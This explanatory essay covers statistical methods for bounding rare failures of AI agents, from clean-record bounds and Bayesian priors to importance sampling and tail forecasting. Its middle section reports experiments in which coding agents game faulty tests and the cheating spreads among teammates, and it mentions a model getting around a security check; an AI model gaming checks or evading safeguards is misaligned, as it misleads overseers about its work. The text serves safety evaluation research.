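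The comparison covers city streets, not motorways, in places with little snow, and according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars use only roads mapped beforehand. It also pools every software release so far. The newest release has driven only part of the 271 million miles, so the record supports a claim about that release only if its failure rate is no higher than its predecessors'. Another shortcut is to extrapolate the falling rate at which human drivers had to take over from test cars. Zhao and colleagues consider such trends useful for planning but not for safety claims.

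### Repeated scenarios and imperfect graders

The rule of three is only as reliable as its assumptions, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives similar bounds for agents on multi-step tasks, cautions that audits don't test those assumptions. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) require that future inputs have exactly the same distribution as those in the record and that the testers detect every failure. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches software into a maintenance mode, and it stops doing its job. That combination never appears in the operating record but occasionally appears in a new user's data.

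Test runs can just as easily fail to be independent. Suppose the company got its 3,000 episodes by writing 100 scenarios and running each one 30 times. An agent that handles a scenario well once will probably do so again, so the later runs add less information. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones and 1 if they always agree. The standard correction, which Kaur recommends reporting, divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 15.5, so the 3,000 runs provide about as much information as 194 independent ones. The bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 65.

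Kaur notes that this correction is only approximate for a record without failures and prefers a model in which each scenario has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution. In this example, that model gives a bound of about 1 in 130, which is half the bound from the correction but still far above 1 in 1,000.

Repeating the same scenarios more times would do little to improve the estimate. By the standard correction, even a million runs of each scenario would count as only 200 independent runs, whereas 3,000 different scenarios, drawn at random from the operational profile, would count as 3,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates for a given prompt settle after about 20 to 50 samples. The company also can't estimate ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from its clean record, because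 every run had the same result. It would have to use something more common than failures, such as minor mistakes.

The right unit to count isn't always obvious. Kaur describes an evaluation of Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a harmful response. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts, so readers cannot work out the rate per response, the rate that matters to users. If an attacker sends a hundred messages, each building on the last, the whole sequence is one trial.

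A grader that misses violations weakens the bound. If it catches a share s of them, failures appear in the record at a rate of s × p, so a clean record shows only that p is at most about 3/(s × n). For 3,000 episodes, the bound is 1 in 500 if the grader catches half of all wrongful deletions, and 1 in 100 if it catches a tenth.

The company can estimate s by planting violations for the grader to find, but the rule of three applies to this test too. A grader that catches all 30 planted deletions may still miss nearly 10% of others like them. Real violations may also be harder to spot than planted ones. If the grader never recognises a certain kind of violation, such as a deletion disguised as a move to a temporary folder, a record of any length gives no bound on how often that kind occurs.

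### Copies that fail together

A company might add a second agent to check the first. If each fails once in a million cases and the failures are independent, both fail on the same case only once in a trillion. Butler and Finelli warn against this calculation, citing an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate teams wrote 27 versions of the same program. Over a million test inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testing may not reveal this dependence. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence implies a joint failure once in 10 billion hours. If the real figure is once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure.

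Copies of one AI agent have even more in common than programs by separate teams, since they run on the same model. They can also influence each other, as *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty visible test, which every correct solution failed. They were told not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if its code passed the faulty test, for example by returning the expected wrong answer for that input.

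Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a file that showed what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round the file was empty, yet 33% of the agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work.

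Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the file still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of that difference disappeared.

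Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, while warnings from honest agents kept it at 12%. Across the networks, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended on the task as well as on the neighbours.

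A fairly careful check confirmed the cheating. A program flagged suspicious code, and language models that did not know the experimental condition read every flagged submission, plus a random tenth of the rest to catch cheats the program missed. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one type of task, so the results don't show how often such a cascade would start in real use.

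Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. By the rule of three, 84 cases without cheating give an upper bound of about 3.5% on its cheating rate. But the cases came from 14 problems with six runs each. If runs on the same problem had a correlation of 0.5, the 84 cases would be equivalent to 24 independent runs, and the bound would be about 12%.

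If a company runs many linked agents, tests of single copies miss situations in which a teammate has already broken a rule. Counting every agent in a team test as a separate trial is also misleading, because the agents' results may be correlated. With a correlation of only 0.1 within a network of 256 agents, the standard correction reduces the 256 results to the equivalent of about ten independent ones. A cautious tester would count each network as one trial. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 networks would then take 2,995 networks without a failure, or about 767,000 agent runs.

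## Can prior knowledge turn a clean record into confidence about all future time?

To calculate the probability that the agent will keep its record clean, which the rule of three does not give, an assessor needs a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the test. After the test, the assessor gives more weight to the rates that made the results likely and less to the others. The calculation again assumes a fixed failure rate p and independent episodes.

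The simplest choice is a flat prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The chance of n clean episodes, (1 − p)^n, then averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of p. By the same calculation, the chance of n + m clean episodes is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance of m more clean episodes after n:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

With m = 1 this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), known as Laplace's rule of succession. For the file agent with 3,000 clean episodes, the chance that the next session is also clean is 99.97%. The chance that every session is clean falls to 75% over a day of 1,000 sessions, just over 50% over another 3,000 sessions, 0.8% over a year of 365,000 sessions, and zero over unlimited time.

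The hazard in this calculation falls because each further success makes high failure rates less plausible. On the kth future episode it is 1/(n + 1 + k). But it falls as slowly as in the example with a daily hazard of 1/(10,000 + k), and the hazards still add up to infinity.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the equivalent result for software that runs continuously. If every failure rate per hour is equally plausible beforehand and the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours. An assessor therefore has to observe a billion failure-free hours before giving the software an even chance of a billion more.

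A more optimistic prior helps only if it already includes most of the confidence that the test is supposed to provide. In one example, the software must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, and the test lasts a thousand hours. One prior that gives 50% after a clean test already gave 45.8% before it, so the test added only about four percentage points.

### A prior chance of perfection

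The result for unlimited time changes completely if the assessor thinks that the failure rate might be exactly zero. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, calls software perfect if it never fails in a specific operating environment, however long it runs there. Let θ be the assessor's prior probability of perfection. If an imperfect agent would fail at rate q, the chance of m clean episodes is

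θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q)^m.

The second term shrinks to zero as m grows, but θ stays the same. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that this constant term explains how regulators can approve aircraft software. Regulators require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the whole life of all aircraft of one type, and the Airbus A320 family had already made over 62 million flights. Test flights cannot support a claim about that many flights, but confidence that the software has no dangerous faults would support a claim about any number.

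Suppose an assessor gives the file agent a 10% chance of being perfect and spreads the other 90% evenly over all failure rates between 0 and 1. A perfect agent is certain to complete 1,000 clean episodes, while an imperfect one does so with an average probability of 1/1,001. A clean test therefore multiplies the odds of perfection by 1,001, from 1:9 to about 111:1, or a probability of 99.1%. That is also the probability that the agent never fails, since any fixed failure rate above zero eventually leads to a failure.

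A single day of testing appears to establish safety for all time mainly because the prior on imperfect agents is flat. That prior implies a 99% chance that an imperfect agent fails more often than once in 100 episodes. Developers would probably have noticed such an agent long before the formal test. If so, the assessor should expect any remaining fault to be rarer, which makes a clean record weaker evidence of perfection. The table keeps θ at 10% and changes only the range over which the other 90% is spread.

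| If imperfect, the failure rate is somewhere between 0 and | Probability of perfection after 1,000 clean episodes | After 1 million clean episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.999% |
| 1 in 100 | 53% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 92% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | 15% |

For each of these priors, a long enough clean test would make the assessor nearly certain of perfection. But how long the test must be depends on how much weight the prior gives to very small failure rates, and the test provides almost no information about those rates.

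### The guarantee that stays at θ

Suppose the assessor can defend the value of θ but nothing about the failure rates of imperfect agents. The confidence that the record then guarantees follows from a short derivation. Put all of the remaining probability, 1 − θ, on a single rate q above zero. By Bayes' rule, the probability of perfection after n clean episodes is

θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q)^n).

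For any fixed n, a small enough q brings (1 − q)^n as close to 1, and the whole expression as close to θ, as we like. No prior that gives perfection a probability of θ can bring the result below θ, because a clean record never lowers the probability of perfection. The guaranteed probability that the agent never fails is therefore exactly θ, whether the agent has completed a thousand clean episodes or a trillion.

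*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced this kind of reasoning, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "a 10% chance of perfection", then looks for the prior that fits these beliefs and gives the worst answer. For a limited future, even this worst answer is much better than θ. The next table compares three assessors who have all seen 1,000 clean episodes.

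| Further clean episodes | Flat prior, no chance of perfection | 10% perfection, flat prior on the rest | 10% perfection, worst case for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.99% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 90.9% | 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.6% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 99.2% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 99.1% | 11% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 99.1% | 10% |

The worst case depends on how far ahead the assessor looks. For the next 1,000 episodes, it is an agent that fails about once in 700, rarely enough to have passed the test by luck but often enough to fail soon. For the next 100,000 episodes, it is an agent that fails about once in 15,000. As the period grows, the worst-case failure rate approaches zero.

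Salako and Muhammad (2025) solve the general problem in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into ranges and gives a probability for each, with a separate probability for exactly zero if that is justified. They prove which prior gives the weakest guarantee. They also prove that if the assessor allows for perfection and the test has no failures, the guaranteed chance of getting through any fixed future period without failure approaches 1 as the test gets longer. If the record is fixed and the future period grows without limit, the guarantee falls to the smallest probability of perfection that the assessor's beliefs allow after the test. When the assessor specifies only θ, this is the result derived above.

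They also calculated how much more testing a cautious assessor needs. An assessor with a flat prior needs 4,602 demands (occasions on which the software has to act) without a failure to be 99% sure that the software will handle the next 46. A more cautious assessor keeps only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assumes the worst within each range. If the middle range ends at 1 in 10,000, this assessor needs 46,861 demands without a failure, about ten times as many.

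A single failure during the test rules out perfection, so the guarantee for unlimited time drops to zero. A developer might fix the fault and start a new count. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing. On that assumption, the guarantee for unlimited time stays at zero no matter how many clean episodes follow.

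Rushby and colleagues suggest building confidence in stages. A regulator who cannot justify approval for the whole life of an aircraft type might approve six months with a small fleet, then use the clean flights from that period to justify a longer one with more aircraft. If θ is 90% and each stage is as long as the whole record so far, the guaranteed chance of a clean stage is about 97%. Seventeen such stages would extend the record from 1,000 flights to more than 100 million, but the guaranteed chance at the outset of completing them all cleanly is still only about 90%. Staging makes each decision easier to justify, but it reduces the lifetime risk only if someone acts on problems found along the way.

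### When more clean tests lower confidence

In the cases so far, each clean episode helped at least a little. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that more clean tests can instead lower confidence when the assessor doubts that the tests are independent. In their example, the assessor starts 75% confident that the software fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000. Confidence in this weaker claim first rises as clean tests accumulate, and then falls.

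A simplified version shows why. Suppose the assessor considers three possibilities:

- With probability 75%, the software fails independently on 1 demand in 100,000.
- With probability 15%, it fails independently on slightly more than 1 in 10,000.
- With probability 10%, it also has this higher rate, but the test results are perfectly correlated, so either every test passes or every test fails.

After 25,000 clean tests, confidence that the software meets the target has risen from 75% to 84%, because software that failed independently at the higher rate would probably have failed by then. Confidence falls to 73% after 100,000 tests and to only 5% after 500,000. By that point, even good software should have failed about five times if the tests were independent. Perfectly correlated tests, where one pass guarantees the rest, explain the long clean record better. Salako and Zhao say this could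 happen in practice if the test cases are all too easy or the checker misses failures.

Confidence no longer declines if the assessor assigns the 75% probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, because perfect software would pass any number of tests. In the simplified example, confidence then rises toward 88% and levels off, because further tests of the same kind can't show whether the software is perfect or the test passes any software. An assessor with these doubts would learn more from a different set of tests or an independent checker than from another million runs.

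### What could justify a θ above zero

A clean record cannot raise the guaranteed chance of unlimited survival above θ, so the case for θ has to come from elsewhere, most naturally from the system's simplicity. Zhao gives the example of a program that compares a sensor reading with a threshold and outputs a single bit. Such a program may have so few lines and branches that its developers can check all of them. Zhao considers a claim that it is perfect more believable than a claim that it fails once in a billion hours. The second claim suggests that the program has a fault and that somebody has managed to measure how rarely that fault causes a failure.

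Careful development and proofs of correctness can also support a higher θ. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that these methods aim to avoid or remove faults, so they are evidence of perfection rather than of any particular failure rate. But they also complain that nobody collects data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Without such data, an assessor may have a sound reason to raise θ but not know by how much.

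An assessor could instead use the history of similar systems. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of systems that passed the same checks turned out to have no safety faults after long use. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini applied Laplace's rule to this kind of argument. Under that rule, a development method that has succeeded ten times out of ten has an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of succeeding on the next project. That may be too optimistic, because the new system may differ from the old ones in a way that matters. It is also hard to know that the ten earlier systems were successes, since a rare fault can stay hidden for decades.

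### Littlewood and Rushby's two channels

A simple program that might be perfect can help complex software by guarding against the complex software's failures. Littlewood worked on this problem in the early 1990s for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The station's main protection system contains about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it is perfect, and was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. A much simpler backup, which does not depend on software, can also shut down the reactor.

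In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) show how to combine evidence about two such channels. Let P_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a given demand, and P_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. They assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does. The system can then fail on a demand only if A fails and B is imperfect, which has probability at most P_A × P_B.

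Two complex channels tend to fail together, because a demand that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. But whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next, so if P_A and P_B are known, a failure of A is no evidence about whether B is perfect. In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and the same misunderstanding of the requirements could undermine both estimates. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes of failure that the channels share. If C is 1 in 100,000, P_A is 1 in 1,000 and P_B is 1 in 100, the system fails on at most about 2 demands in 100,000. They chose a cautious value for P_B because, as they acknowledge, nobody has much experience of estimating it.

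For longer periods, the same assumptions give a probability of at least one failure in n demands of at most

C + P_B × (1 − (1 − P_A)^n).

This is about 0.6% over 1,000 demands and 1% over unlimited time. The complex channel's reliability delays a failure, but the system can avoid failure forever only if the simple channel is perfect.

The company could give its file agent a similar second channel. A shield, a filter between the agent and its environment that lets through only permitted actions, could check every deletion against a list of permissions from the files' owners. If the shield has a 99% chance of being perfect, the risk that the agent ever gets a wrongful deletion past it is about 1%, plus the risk from shared causes. The agent itself wouldn't have to be smaller or more predictable.

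However, both channels can fail from a shared cause. If the agent can edit the list of permissions, one error can defeat both. The agent must also have no other way to delete files, since a model like OpenAI's, which got around a security check in small steps, might find one. Littlewood and Rushby describe an aviation case in which a working monitor did not help. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the pumps could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed.

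### Could a large neural network earn a θ?

The literature on self-driving cars gives little reason to think it can. Salako and Zhao write that the software in these cars cannot be expected to be fault-free, because it uses imperfect machine learning for a complex task. They therefore assume that its rate of fatal accidents is above zero. Zhao and colleagues add that machine learning rules out most established methods of gaining assurance before a system is used. They are more optimistic about simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which could work without machine learning and could therefore be checked conventionally.

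An agent driven by a language model writes its commands one token, or fragment of text, at a time, and the standard formula gives every possible next token a positive probability. If the software picks tokens at random from the full list, any command the agent can write has some chance of appearing, including a wrongful deletion. Many systems discard the least likely tokens first, which can make that chance exactly zero in a particular situation. To claim perfection, an assessor would have to know that it is zero in every situation the agent can encounter.

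The record of similar systems makes even a θ of 10% hard to defend. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, all seven models sometimes overlooked an earlier instruction. Laplace's rule would still give an eighth model a 1 in 9 chance of never doing so, but that figure comes almost entirely from the flat prior. An assessor who used it as θ, with a flat prior on the nonzero failure rates, would be 99% sure after 1,000 clean episodes that the model would never overlook an instruction. A value close to zero is more reasonable for a language model acting alone. A higher value is much easier to justify for the shield, but only for the actions that the shield can check.

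If the company needs the agent for only ten years, it doesn't have to show that the agent is perfect. Zhao notes that in practice a long clean record is not enough to distinguish perfect software from software with an extremely low failure rate. At 1,000 sessions a day, an agent that fails once in a billion sessions has only a 0.4% chance of failing within ten years. A neural network might achieve such a rate, but few developers could run the 3 billion clean episodes needed to show it, so most of the evidence would have to come from sources other than testing.

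## How are failures too rare to appear in a test estimated?

A tester who waits for failures to happen by chance needs about 100 million episodes, enough to see about 100 failures, to estimate a failure rate of one in a million to within about 10%. Testers need far fewer episodes if they make failures more common and correct the estimate for the change, break a failure into a chain of less rare events, or extrapolate from the riskiest cases in a small sample.

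### Importance sampling

Suppose the file agent makes a wrongful deletion in one episode in a million. The testers build an altered version that does so in one episode in ten, for example by training it to delete things. They run the altered agent n times and give each run x a weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the original agent would have produced exactly this run and q(x) is the same probability for the altered agent. Language models supply these probabilities token by token. To estimate the original failure rate, the testers add up the weights of the runs that contain a failure and divide by n. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

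In 1,000 runs, the altered agent makes about 100 wrongful deletions. Their weights average 1/100,000, so they add up to about 0.001. Dividing by the 1,000 runs gives an estimated failure rate of one in a million for the original agent. If the weights are nearly equal, the standard error is about 10% of that estimate. The original agent would need about 110 million runs to give the same accuracy.

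The estimate is unbiased (right on average over many repetitions) as long as the altered agent can produce every failure that the original can. A single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose half of the original agent's wrongful deletions come from misread dates and half from confused folder names, and the altered agent makes only the date mistakes more often. Nearly every test of 1,000 runs then contains no folder mistake and gives a precise-looking figure that is half the true rate. About one test in 2,000 contains a folder mistake and gives a rate a thousand times too high, which brings the average up to the true rate.

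Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to harmful answers. The most likely answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer when they sampled 10,000 answers to each. To measure such rates with fewer samples, they made unsafe versions of each model by shifting its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, 10,000 direct samples contain only about one failure if the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so the comparison is a weak check on estimates of rarer failures.

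The same method showed that the rate can depend heavily on wording. The estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for a rewording with much the same meaning. A very low rate for one phrasing is therefore weak evidence of how often users will see a failure.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated rates as low as one in a billion. Its method trains an altered version of the model toward the failure while limiting how far it departs from the original, because unrestrained training tends to concentrate on a few easy ways of failing. For events rarer than one in 10 million in the simplest setting tested, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. The estimates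 were still rough. On GPT-2 Small with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates fell within, on average, a factor of about 16 of the true rate. The tests covered only two small models, since checking the method against known rates takes very many samples.

Yang and colleagues developed the method with autonomous agents in mind, but they tested it on generated text. Long runs are difficult because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at all its steps. Suppose the ratio at each step of a failing run varies by 10% around its average, independently of the other steps. Over 100 steps, each failing run then provides about a third as much information as it would with equal weights. Over 1,000 steps, about 21,000 failing runs provide only as much information as one would with equal weights. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, which also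 multiplies the ratios, but they leave testing it to future work.

### Measuring a common failure and extrapolating back

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a way to rely less on the weights. They studied models that developers had fine-tuned, or trained further, to avoid a particular failure. One example is code that compares two secret tokens in a way whose running time leaks information about them. Let M be the model before fine-tuning and N the model after it. The researchers define a family of models that choose the next token u with

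log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α × (log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)) + a constant.

Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and α = 0 gives the model before fine-tuning. Values above zero move the model in the opposite direction from fine-tuning, so failures become more common.

The logarithm of the failure rate rises roughly linearly with α until failures become very common. In the secret-token example, 124 of 1,024 runs failed at α = 4.5. These runs also give the slope of the line, because the token probabilities show how much more likely each failing text becomes as α increases. The researchers then extend the line back to α = −1 to estimate the failure rate there.

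Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates, which were as low as about 1 in 100,000. But the line may not be straight, and a small error in its slope causes a larger error in the estimate the further the line is extended. For example, if the rate falls sixfold for each unit of α but the estimated slope implies fivefold, the estimate at α = −1 is 2.7 times too high.

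Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same runs by importance sampling. This was more accurate than extrapolation for short pieces of code, where the failure always took the same form. For longer code, where the failure took several forms and amplification did not reproduce them all, reweighting was sometimes far off and extrapolation was more accurate.

### Estimating a failure without finding one

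Both approaches need examples of the failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for a method that does not. They estimated how often a small language model, given random inputs, would rank a particular token as the most likely next one, and checked their estimates against counts from about 4.3 billion inputs. Their importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that trigger the token and gave an estimate of zero if they found none.

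Their alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each activation produced by ordinary inputs into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every favouring part with every remainder. This turns 10,000 inputs into 100 million artificial activations, and the method counts how many would lead the model to choose the token. The estimate is valid only if the two parts vary independently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison for tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the decomposition tended to overestimate their rates. In a safety assessment, an overestimate is usually less dangerous than an underestimate, although it could lead a developer to reject an acceptable agent.

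### Splitting a failure into stages

Some failures build up gradually. Suppose one in ten of the file agent's episodes reaches a folder that belongs to someone else, one in ten of those goes on to lose track of the owner's instructions, and so on through six stages, the last of which is the wrongful deletion. Then

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 given stage 1) × … × P(stage 6 given stage 5) = 0.1^6,

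or one in a million. The testers run 1,000 episodes and save the state of the roughly 100 that reach stage 1. They start 1,000 new runs from copies of those states, save the ones that reach stage 2, and continue in the same way. Multiplying the six observed proportions gives the failure rate. This method is known as splitting.

With 1,000 runs and a probability of 0.1, the squared relative error of each proportion is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. Over six stages these errors add up to 0.054, whose square root is about 0.23. This means 6,000 runs, most of them partial, can estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million failure with a relative error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same accuracy. In practice the error is somewhat larger, because runs that start from the same saved state tend to turn out alike.

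*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rate of rare failures by copying half-written answers that look as if they may turn harmful and giving each copy less weight. Suppose a model has started 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and 10 of them look risky. The method replaces those 10 with 500 copies that share their total weight of 1%, so each copy has a weight of 0.00002. It thins the other 990 to 500, which share the remaining 99%. If five of the risky copies turn out harmful and none of the other answers do, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000.

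Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the method groups the answers. But the method saves samples only if the groups separate answers that are heading for a failure from those that are not. Liu and colleagues use the model's activations to tell these apart. Splitting would not help to find a wrongful deletion that comes from one mistyped command in an episode that looked normal until then, because nothing earlier in the episode would signal the failure.

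Stages can also be levels of severity. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often random prompts make a model produce an extremely long response. They sent 1,000 prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, kept the 100 that gave the longest responses, and slightly changed those to make 900 new prompts. They repeated this until many responses reached 20,000 tokens. The cut-off for the top tenth rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118, and about a third of the final batch reached the target. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, and estimating it took 3,700 runs.

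Eshra and colleagues checked four cases by direct sampling, and their average estimates agreed with the direct ones. But the prompts were strings of tokens drawn from a mathematical distribution, and using a different distribution changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. They therefore present the figures as a way to compare models, not as forecasts of what users will see.

Response length is easy to measure, but many safety failures have no natural scale. *SCARCE* (2026) makes this point about violations of a safety policy and proposes learning a scale from data. Parulekar and Liu studied single-token failures, so they could use the margin between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token. Splitting on this margin gave less biased estimates than Wu and Hilton's decomposition, but with more scatter from token to token. Some of the worst underestimates arose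 because the method samples from a fitted distribution of activations, which can differ from the real one where failures are rare.

Another drawback of making new cases by changing old ones is that it can miss failures that look quite different from anything found so far. The method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) produces new texts by altering ones it has already sampled. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it found none.

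For an agent, testers must also save and copy the environment, including the files the agent has changed and the messages it has sent. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) searches a tree of the agent's possible outputs and the environment's responses instead of sampling runs at random. It considers only runs whose probability is above a limit that depends on their length, and reports the share of their total probability that belongs to safe runs. A perfect score means that every run above the limit is safe, but it doesn't show how often the agent fails in less likely runs, where the rarest failures would be.

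### Forecasting the worst of many queries

In some deployments, most of the risk comes from a few unusual requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. A query can get a harmless answer in a test and still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. A test that measures these probabilities can therefore show how likely the riskiest queries are to cause a failure, even if none occurs during the test.

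Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which serves as a forecast for the riskiest of n queries. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large n

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

with positive constants C and k. Taking logarithms again turns this into a straight line, which Jones and colleagues fit to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and then extend to larger n.

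Suppose the line gives a probability of 10^(−6) for the riskiest query in 100 and 10^(−4) for the riskiest in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and the formula implies that it shrinks by a third each time n grows tenfold. So the forecast is about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all trying to get a model to explain how to make the substance. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared them with the true value for the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Forecasts made from 900 queries for the riskiest of 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must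 have been much further off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries rather than just the riskiest.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling many answers to every query takes a lot of compute. Importance sampling can estimate the probability of any harmful answer with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues used it on 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, and found that the estimates for 30% of them predicted the highest risks among the rest. But this was a much easier test than forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, because the larger group had only 2.3 times as many queries and the random split put rewordings of the same request in both groups.

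Jones and colleagues also varied the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. They forecast how likely the model was to choose power-seeking and similar answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points. They caution that such answers may not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the test is large enough for its ten riskiest queries to lie on the straight part of the curve. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times as large as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the forecasts to extend to billions of queries, but forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line by a factor of a million, and no data show that the line stays straight that far.

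### Replaying real conversations

Developers can get realistic test queries from the users of their previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes real conversations with the previous model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next response. Another model then checks the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of responses that show each kind of misbehaviour is its forecast rate for the new model.

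The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Across three of the releases, the forecasts and the rates measured later had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because the rates of different kinds of misbehaviour ranged from under 1 to over 100 per 100,000 responses. With a range that wide, a method can get a high correlation by ranking the kinds correctly, even if it predicts changes in their rates poorly.

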